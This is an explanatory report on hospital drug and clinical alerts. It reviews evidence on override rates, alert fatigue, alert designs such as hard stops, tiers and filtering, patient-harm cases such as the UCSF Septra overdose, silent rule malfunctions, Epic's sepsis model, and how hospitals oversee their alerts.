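The researchers found 29 adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a drug, among the 423 sampled cases in which the patient received the drug the alert was about. These events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the overrides caused the whole difference, about one in 20 inappropriate overrides led to an event that a better decision would have avoided. But the difference may have other causes, because sicker patients tend to need riskier drug combinations and also to have more complications.

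In the intensive care study the gap was wider, with 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. But they judged 52 of the 56 events to be only possibly due to the drug. Many were a lengthened QT interval, an ECG change that raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but is not an injury the patient would feel.

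One event was fatal. The patient already had a very long QT interval and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug, and quetiapine for agitation. A clinician overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. From the chart, reviewers could conclude only that the override was possibly related.

Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. A systematic review that searched the literature to the end of 2024, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight eligible controlled studies and describes the effect on patient outcomes as unproven. The evidence that bad overrides are associated with harm is stronger than the evidence that interaction alerts, as clinicians use them, prevent it.

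### Overload or desensitisation?

Clinicians override many alerts because the alerts are irrelevant, but irrelevance cannot easily explain why they overrode 87% of the most severe interaction alerts. Researchers usually attribute such failures to alert fatigue, by which they mean at least two things. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and the other is desensitisation, in which they respond to an alert less and less as they get used to it. Hospitals should send fewer useless alerts if the problem is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

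Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas with records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York, from 2010 to mid-2013. Each clinician typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders, for example to give a flu vaccine or test a diabetic patient's blood.

The results for reminders fit overload, apparently caused more by having many reminders to sort through in one visit than by being busy. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. It did not vary with the number of patients or visits the clinician had.

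Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but still accepted only 0.9%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology may make them more willing to follow the software's advice.

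To test desensitisation, the researchers tracked six new reminders from the month each was introduced. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. This happened only with the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and late in the season many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

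This is weak evidence against desensitisation. There were only six new reminders, and the clinicians already had more than 90 others in use, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

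The finding about repeats fits either explanation. The researchers treated repeats as a source of overload, because each one takes effort to dismiss and is unlikely to contain new information. But a clinician who ignores a warning after seeing it five times for the same patient could equally be called desensitised or consistent. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Those later decisions were right if the first one was right and nothing had changed.

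The study was also observational, so differences between patients could account for some of its results. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, the opposite of what would be expected if overload led them to dismiss alerts. The researchers suspect that these clinicians' patients took more drugs and differed in ways the data did not capture. Similar unmeasured differences could have exaggerated the effect of extra reminders.

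In the Washington study, Bryant and colleagues tested overload from drug alerts more directly by checking whether doctors who saw more alerts overrode a larger share. They found no significant correlation. The number of alerts a doctor saw accounted for about 3% of the variation in override rates, and they concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute. But the 461 physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day.

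But the test could easily have missed an effect. The average doctor saw about five alerts over four days, too few to give a reliable override rate for each doctor. Doctors overrode 93% of all alerts, so those who saw the most could not have had a much higher rate. The study also counted only the alerts from those four days, whereas a doctor's habits may come from years of earlier ones.

Cho and colleagues found the opposite over a longer period. In three years of outpatient kidney alerts, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who triggered 20 or fewer. Fatigue may explain the difference, but frequent overriding could also cause more alerts. A doctor who overrides the alert and keeps the patient on the drug may trigger it again at the next renewal, while a doctor who switches drugs will not.

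The overload explanation has some support for reminders but remains largely untested for drug alerts, because clinicians accept so few of them that studies could not detect much of a decline in acceptance. One study supports the desensitisation explanation, and one weak test counts against it.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers have made little progress on this question partly because they rarely specify what counts as alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) and found only one with an operational definition of fatigue, meaning a stated way to tell whether it is present. That review used the number of alerts, a suspected cause of fatigue, as a proxy for fatigue itself. By this measure, a hospital that halved its alerts would halve its fatigue even if clinicians kept ignoring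 the important ones. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue is more likely if clinicians override all kinds of alert at similar rates, and less likely if they are selective. By that standard, the Massachusetts evidence conflicts. In the study of high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of the most severe alerts and 96% of the others, which suggests that severity made little difference to them. In the intensive care units, doctors overrode about 97% of dose and kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Doctors who accept nearly every alert of one type are still reading alerts, and may have learned which types are worth reading. However, the reviewers thought that most of the few alerts about older patients that doctors overrode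 deserved a better response.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. A doctor would count as fatigued after gradually ceasing to act on true allergy alerts, but not for correctly overriding a hundred false ones. Nobody has validated the measure, and using it would take a lot of work because someone has to judge from patients' charts which responses were appropriate. It would also miss clinicians who were already ignoring important alerts when the baseline was set. The clinics Ancker studied, where physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts, may have had no earlier period of good responses to compare with.

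## Which alert and screen designs changed what clinicians did?

Several designs have changed what clinicians prescribe, but researchers have rarely checked whether patients were better off. One of the largest effects came from a trial of an alert that blocked orders for a dangerous pair of drugs. An ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients got drugs they needed late or not at all. Hospitals have also ranked alerts by severity, filtered them, made them less intrusive, sent them to pharmacists, and asked doctors to justify orders in writing.

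A new design can reduce the number of alerts, get more alerts accepted, improve orders or reduce harm to patients, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A hospital can reduce its alerts by switching off useful ones, and a doctor who accepts a false alert may replace a good order with a worse one. A better order may make no difference to a patient who would not have been harmed anyway. In the table, a dash means the studies did not test that outcome.

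| Design | Fewer alerts | More accepted alerts | Better orders | Less patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers | – | Yes, but no randomised trial | – | – |
| Hard stop | – | Yes, in a randomised trial | Unclear | –, and it delayed treatment for four patients |
| Non-interruptive display | Fewer interruptions, by design | No, doctors accepted interruptive alerts more often | Yes, but no randomised trial | Possibly, in one study of kidney damage |
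| Routing to pharmacists | Fewer for doctors, by design | Probably | Yes, in a randomised trial | – |
| Filtering by patient or ward | Yes | Slightly | Yes, in a randomised trial | Possibly, through shorter intensive care stays |
| Guided doses and suggested orders | – | – | Mixed | Possibly, through shorter hospital stays |
| Written justification | – | – | Yes, in a randomised trial, while the prompts lasted | – |

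The measured acceptance rate for alerts depends on how researchers count. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found two common methods. Some researchers count clicks inside the alert box, while others also search the patient's chart for later changes to the order. In three studies that used both methods, searching the chart raised the rate from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66%, and from 18% to 47%. A hospital could therefore appear to double its acceptance rate by changing how it counts. Searching the chart gives a higher figure partly because it can include changes the doctor would have made without the alert.

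Hussain and colleagues did not count a promise to monitor the patient as acceptance. They cite Slight and colleagues, who found evidence of monitoring in the charts in only 36% of cases where the prescriber had promised it.

### Severity tiers

A tiered system ranks alerts by danger and interrupts more forcefully for the worst ones. A mild drug interaction might produce a note at the side of the screen, and the most dangerous a hard stop. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, only one of which displayed alerts in tiers.

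Clinicians complied with 29% of 31,876 alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% of 39,474 at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%, but the first hospital used hard stops for these, so the 100% is weak evidence about clinicians' judgment. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, and compliance with them was also 29% with tiers and 10% without. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and two hospitals are too few to average out such differences.

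In most later studies, clinicians accepted more severe alerts more often, but the size of the effect varied. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, describes an analysis of 50,788 interaction alerts in which the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts. The odds were 4.75 times as high for alerts with good visual display, such as clear colours and shapes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an e-prescribing study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before.

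Ranking an alert as highly severe may have little effect if clinicians can still click past it, as they did with 87% of the most severe interaction alerts at the Massachusetts health centre.

### The hard-stop trial

The best test of a hard stop involved warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same two drugs as in the case of the woman with the urinary infection. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It took place at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, where some clinicians kept prescribing the two together even though pharmacists phoned to warn them about bleeding.

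Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to either a new alert or the existing phone calls. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. It was a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get around it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

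The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, where the computer recorded alerts without showing them. After adjustment for the type of clinician, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

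Every month, the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the alert had delayed or prevented, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two patients got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert, because it was so sure the alert would work.

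The alert clearly changed what clinicians did at the screen. The trial does not show whether it protected patients, because the researchers did not count bleeds in either group. The results also rest on fewer people than the trial's size suggests, since only 100 clinicians, ordering for 96 patients, triggered the alert or would have triggered it. The four delays among the 52 patients in the hard-stop group amount to about one in 13. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert, which appeared at once, over a pharmacist who might phone later.

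The wording of the message may have caused some of the trouble. It told clinicians ordering the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed it, but its only instruction to clinicians ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first, even though some patients need both drugs. After the trial, the hospitals relied on pharmacists' calls, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. If the woman's doctor had already planned daily clotting tests, a hard stop would have delayed a reasonable order.

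Hard stops make more sense for orders that are wrong for every patient, such as an impossible dose. In one study, a children's intensive care unit had fewer prescribing errors after the hospital introduced a mix of hard stops and ordinary alerts for doses outside the permitted range.

### Alerts that do not interrupt

A non-interruptive alert appears on the screen, for example beside the order, and lets the doctor keep working. It suits minor warnings because the doctor can ignore a false one without clicking anything. But the doctor may also never notice a true one.

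Interruptive alerts take up little of most clinicians' time. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million alerts over 17 months at the Duke University Health System, excluding drug interaction alerts. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds, and the typical clinician spent less than a minute a month on them. The busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts and 13 minutes a month. The researchers suspect that breaking a doctor's concentration does more harm than the lost time. Only 4.3% of the alerts concerned patient safety, and many of the rest asked for missing data or billing details, so a hospital could make many alerts non-interruptive without changing any safety warnings.

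Deciding whether drug alerts should interrupt clinicians is harder. Fierce Healthcare reported on a study that examined 4,077 drug pairs, which had triggered 158,794 alerts in six months, to find low-priority interactions that didn't need interruptive alerts. A hospital that makes those alerts less intrusive then has to find out whether doctors still act on them. In one before-and-after study in the 2022 review, clinicians accepted more interaction alerts when they were interruptive.

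*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) includes four studies of purely passive alerts, all of which reported better prescribing. One also reported less kidney damage. None was a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain and colleagues concluded that role tailoring was the only alternative alert design that appeared to raise prescribers' acceptance. Tiered alerts, one-click corrections and compulsory override reasons did not. With role tailoring, a hospital can send an alert to pharmacists, who already check prescriptions, and let them decide whether to contact the doctor. In the 22 studies that searched charts for changes, doctors accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.6% of the advice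 that reached them in other ways.

That comparison is weaker than the gap suggests, partly because only seven studies used other methods. Four sent alerts to pharmacists, two mailed or faxed advice to doctors, and one let doctors start a review themselves. The pharmacists' alerts covered subjects such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with weak kidneys, so doctors may have been responding to the subject as much as to the pharmacist. Hussain and colleagues also left out hard stops, because they wanted to know what prescribers did when free to refuse.

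Pharmacists probably help by discarding irrelevant alerts before the doctor hears about them. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that people take advice more readily from a polite colleague than from an on-screen alert in red capitals. These benefits are not guaranteed, and in the Philadelphia trial, pharmacists' phone calls changed far fewer orders within ten minutes than the hard stop did.

There is better evidence that alerts help pharmacists catch errors themselves. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues, 2013) reviewed five studies of alerts that appear when a pharmacist enters a prescription, and all five reported improvements. In a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results, 33% of the prescriptions for the targeted drugs were inappropriate, compared with 49% under usual care. In another study, pharmacies dispensed dangerous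 pairs of drugs together 31% less often after alerts began. These studies show that alerting pharmacists is better than not alerting them, but did not test whether it works better than alerting doctors.

Routing alerts can also move the overload from one profession to another. Bell and colleagues cite research in which hospital pharmacists had trouble picking out the most important alerts and found some alerts invalid or irrelevant.

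### Filtering alerts

Most drug alerts are false because dangerous orders are rare. Filtering is meant to remove the false alerts before anyone sees them. For example, the software might suppress a warning about high potassium if a recent blood test was normal.

St. Jude Children's Research Hospital linked its drug interaction alerts to patients' laboratory data, among other changes. Interaction alerts fell by about 40%, and by up to 82% for attending physicians, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site. The site also reports that the changes led to two patient safety events, but it gives no comparable count from before. The project required information technology, pharmacy and clinical staff to work together, and Medical Xpress' *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019) adds that an advisory group continued to meet regularly to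 evaluate alerts. Alert filters need continuing work, and a team that copies another hospital's settings may remove warnings its own patients need.

A cruder filter switches off a whole class of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before an urban medical centre turned off these alerts with the five months after. Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, while the number of interaction alerts apparently fell from 19,217 to 4,461. At those rates, clinicians accepted about 400 alerts before the change and 170 after it. So although the acceptance rate nearly doubled, alerts prompted fewer than half as many changes to orders. That may be acceptable if the lost changes were trivial, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate whether they were.

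Another approach leaves the alert in place and adds the patient's data to it, so that the doctor can judge the danger quickly. Duke and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in primary care and found no effect on prescribing. Across both groups, doctors accepted 16.4% of alerts. They were less likely to accept an alert that displayed a dangerous potassium level. They may have already known about the problem and had a plan for it, although the acceptance figures don't show whether they had.

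The most encouraging result comes from Dutch intensive care units. Bakker and colleagues (2024) tailored drug interaction alerts to intensive care and introduced them unit by unit in random order, using the units still waiting as the comparison. Bell and colleagues report that patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care. Length of stay is an indirect measure of drug injuries, but a closer one than an override rate. This trial and the St. Jude project suggest that filtering works best when a hospital decides which warnings matter for its own patients. Junior doctors also asked for this in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026).

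### Defaults and suggested orders

Unlike an alert, which appears after the doctor has chosen, a default influences the choice itself. For example, the order form might open with a lower dose already filled in for an older patient, and that dose stands unless the doctor changes it. A good default therefore requires no interruption or extra clicks.

Guided dosing works in a similar way by offering a suitable dose while the doctor fills in the order. In a non-randomised study that Bell and colleagues include, Chertow and colleagues found better prescribing and shorter stays with guided dosing for hospital patients with poor kidney function.

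The software can also suggest a second order to go with the first, such as a clotting test when a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic that interacts with it. This could help doctors who promise to monitor a patient and then forget, because they could order the test before leaving the screen. Three non-randomised studies in Bell and colleagues' review found that such prompts improved prescribing, but the only randomised trial that measured their effect separately found no improvement.

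Prompts that suggest an alternative to the doctor's choice also have a mixed record. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested one that offered other treatments when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics do not help. Such prescribing did not fall significantly more than in the control group.

Defaults can also cause automation bias. A doctor who trusts the form may sign an order for the wrong dose without considering it, and no alert would appear because the software proposed the dose.

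### Written justifications

Meeker and colleagues had more success with what they called accountable justification. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for an illness such as bronchitis or flu, the EHR prompted the doctor for a written reason, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. The 18-month trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Practices received one or more of three interventions, or none. Another of the three was a monthly email comparing each doctor's inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

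Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the controls, who had received the same guideline education. Accountable justification reduced it by a further 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had found no significant effect, but inappropriate prescribing in that pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, so there was little left for the prompts to reduce.

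The benefit faded once the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the following year, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control group's continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. By the end, those two groups no longer differed significantly, but doctors who had received the comparison emails still prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the controls. The researchers suggest that the doctors who got emails may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity, whereas those who got prompts could quickly notice that the prompts had gone.

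Two differences may explain why this worked when compulsory reasons for overriding drug alerts did not appear to help in Hussain and colleagues' review. A colleague may well read a sentence defending an antibiotic for a cold, whereas a doctor who picks "will monitor" from a menu expects nobody to read it. The antibiotic decision was also easier to judge, since guidelines advise against antibiotics for these illnesses, while many overrides of interaction alerts are correct. Meeker and colleagues did not test visible reasons against hidden ones, so either explanation could be right.

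Writing a reason takes a few seconds. At Duke, clinicians spent a median of 7.1 seconds on inpatient alerts that required a reply, compared with just over two seconds on those they could close with one click. Clinicians get faster with practice, and perhaps also put less thought into their answers. When Duke introduced an alert asking doctors to explain a patient's high blood pressure, they spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on.

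### Effects on patients

The most recent broad review of whether alerts improve care, by Bell and colleagues, covers 69 studies, mostly from before October 2023. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing. Stronger studies found improvement less often, with eight of the 13 randomised trials reporting it compared with 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no benefit.

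What an alert warns about may matter as much as its design. In studies where one type of alert could be isolated, dose-range checks improved prescribing in six of seven, while drug interaction alerts did so in five of ten, possibly because a flagged dose is often too high, whereas a patient may need both interacting drugs.

Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls, and two found no significant difference. The other two were the Philadelphia trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. The researchers considered the infection rate still acceptable. The alert was meant to change prescribing, and a study that measured only prescribing would have missed the rise in infections.

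## What harm reached patients, and what did hospital oversight catch?

Decision support improves care modestly on average, but it has also contributed to serious injuries, and hospitals have often been slow to notice when it fails. The broadest evidence of the benefit comes from trials comparing clinicians who had software prompts for recommended steps, such as ordering a test or giving a vaccine, with clinicians who did not. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 such trials with about 1.2 million patients. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or about one extra patient in 17. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so more than half would go without it even with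 the software.

The results varied widely, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain why. In the most successful quarter of trials, the gain was between 10 and 62 points. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but allowing for both left the variation almost unchanged. Trials that made clinicians give a reason for declining the advice gained 4.8 points more than the others, whereas Hussain and colleagues found no such benefit from requiring a reason to override drug alerts. Both findings come from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. A hospital therefore cannot predict from these trials whether a new prompt will work well.

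The effect on patients' health was much smaller. Thirty trials reported outcomes such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, had a bleed or died, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Even if a drug spared one in ten of the patients who took it from a complication, giving it to another 5.8% of patients would cut complications by only about 0.6 percentage points. The trials are consistent with a small benefit to patients but do not establish one.

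They also reveal little about injuries that the software helps to cause. A trial of vaccination reminders counts vaccinations and would not detect a drug overdose that began with a confusing order form. Most of what researchers know about such injuries comes from individual cases.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ pills of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. Septra is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same antibiotic as in the warfarin example. The boy, who was in hospital for a colonoscopy, had a rare condition that causes repeated infections and normally took one pill twice a day. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician and patient safety expert, interviewed the staff involved and centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

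Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her first order to 160 mg, the amount in one pill. The order form had kept the unit from that first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when the resident typed 160, the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. Because each pill contained 160 mg, the number of pills equalled his weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38.5.

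The resident and the pharmacist each received an overdose alert and clicked out of it. According to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. The pharmacist was sharing a small room with three colleagues and was also getting alerts about other drugs. The system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy, according to Seegert in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, but hospital-wide totals don't show what the resident and the pharmacist read before they clicked.

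The order then went to UCSF's $7 million robot, which packed what the order specified. In the past, a pharmacy technician would have poured the pills from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist about the order (Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015)). When the hospital automated the counting, it also removed this unplanned check.

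The last person who could have stopped the dose was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her, and that she thought of asking the head nurse but decided not to because she was busy. The nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scanner to show whether it was right.

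But the scanner only compared the drug in her hand with the order. When she scanned the first pill, the system confirmed the drug and showed that 38 more were needed. This is a clear case of automation bias, because she had noticed evidence against the dose but gave her own doubts less weight than the computer's confirmation.

The boy did not object either, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

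A series of checks protects patients best when the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. If five independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in 100,000 gets past all five. At UCSF, the nurse took the earlier approvals as evidence that the dose was correct, so her check was not independent of the earlier ones. The robot and the scanner could not have caught the error, because both worked from the order. A hard stop would also have suited this order, which was for an impossible dose, 38 times the usual one.

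UCSF fired nobody and made the case public. It later changed both its software and its internal processes, according to Seegert.

A similar sequence ended in a death in *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case described by CRICO, which insures Harvard-affiliated hospitals against malpractice claims. A woman moved to a rehabilitation facility with an order for ten times her usual dose of digoxin, a heart drug. Her home medication list gave the right number without a unit, and staff had not checked the order against it. The facility's pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, overrode it, and did not phone the doctor, although hospital policy required the call. A nurse then copied the dose into the administration record.

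These cases show how decision support can fail, but not how often it does. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors in which researchers attributed 6% to technology. He considers that an underestimate, because an error report may not mention technology when a doctor ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day. The figure also excludes unreported errors. Wachter still thinks patients are far safer with computers than without them, as he told UCSF, his university, in *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

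### Rules that stop working

The staff at UCSF could at least see the dose on the screen. When an alert rule stops working, clinicians see no sign of the failure, because a safe order also produces no alert.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one, doctors stopped getting reminders to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The drug's internal code had changed, but the rule that triggered the reminder still used the old one. In another, reminders to test children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited a rule. The researchers concluded that malfunctions often last for long periods, and that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect.

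They also surveyed the physicians in charge of information systems at other organisations, and 27 of the 29 who responded had experienced a malfunction. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports the causes:

| Cause of malfunction | Share of respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Upgrade of the EHR software | 62% |
| Change to codes or data fields | 62% |
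| Rule switched on or off by accident | 41% |
| Upgrade of another clinical system | 34% |
| Database corruption or other system fault | 24% |

With only 29 respondents, these percentages are rough, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to answer. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns of failure across organisations and EHR systems, including trouble with upgrades and with moving rules from one computing environment to another.

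Rules can also be wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a rule that included routes that deliver little of the drug to the bloodstream, so it might warn about a skin cream as if it were a tablet. Some of the nine produced false alerts and others suppressed true ones. Clinicians are more likely to discover false alerts than suppressed ones, because they see the false alerts.

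A decision support rule that fails silently may be worse than no rule. In the e-prescribing experiment, students missed dangerous drugs more often when the software gave no warning about them than when they knew they had no decision support, though a false alert may also have distracted them. Doctors who depend on a reminder likewise find it hard to notice when it stops appearing.

### The sepsis model

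A prediction model can work as its developer intended and still perform poorly. Epic, a major US supplier of EHRs, offers a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The study tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

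Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the stay with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own figures were 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Alerts would have been most useful for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 such patients, out of 2,552 with sepsis.

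A doctor on one ward would have seen many false alerts and perhaps a few missed cases, too little evidence to tell a weak model from bad luck. Finding the problem required thousands of records and a team with time to analyse them. The study covered one academic centre, and its counts of missed cases and false alarms depended on the alert threshold. A lower threshold could have caught more sepsis, but only by flagging even more patients.

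The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The 2021 results therefore describe an older version, but they are still a good reason to test any model on a hospital's own patients before turning on its alerts.

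### How hospitals oversee their alerts

In many hospitals, a committee of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and software specialists decides which alerts to use. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) recommends that the committee assess every proposed alert, then review it one, three and six months after launch to see how often it appears, how often clinicians override it and whether it has achieved its purpose. Each alert also needs an owner, a person or department that knows why it exists and can decide to change it.

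The Mayo Clinic's experience shows how much such a committee has to oversee. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined six months of hospital alerts from 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. About 1,500 different alerts could interrupt staff, but 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The researchers showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 experts and asked why staff dismissed them. The table lists four of these alerts.

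| Alert | Times triggered | Override rate | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | It appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished |
| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | An existing diagnosis such as depression triggers it, whatever the reason for admission |
| Allergies not verified | 101,397 | 98% | It appears if a doctor opens the allergy section before a nurse or pharmacist has finished |
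| Incomplete blood transfusion record | 117,186 | 96% | It asks for documentation that staff cannot complete at that point |

Most of these alerts appear to the wrong person or at the wrong time, so retraining staff to take them seriously would accomplish little. The committee also could not delete them all, because it linked four of the eight alerts with consistently high numbers of overrides to regulatory requirements, including the one for blood transfusions.

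Another alert, which warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, had begun firing far more often in April 2023. The expert panel was not familiar with the alert, and software specialists found no fault in its logic. Interviews with staff pointed to a likelier explanation. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19 at about the same time. The alert had also been built for infection control administrators, and someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. Mayo had required a follow-up report within three months of launching a new alert, which could not catch a problem caused by a policy change years later. The committee has since added dashboards for continuous monitoring. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for faulty alerts and did not test whether fixing them made patients safer.

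#### Deciding which alerts to retire

Wachter argues that a hospital should remove any alert that people dismiss every time it appears, because unnecessary alerts make necessary ones easier to ignore. An override log makes such alerts easy to find. But clinicians at the Massachusetts health centre wrongly overrode most alerts about the most severe drug interactions. A committee working from the log alone might have removed those alerts, even though patients needed them most.

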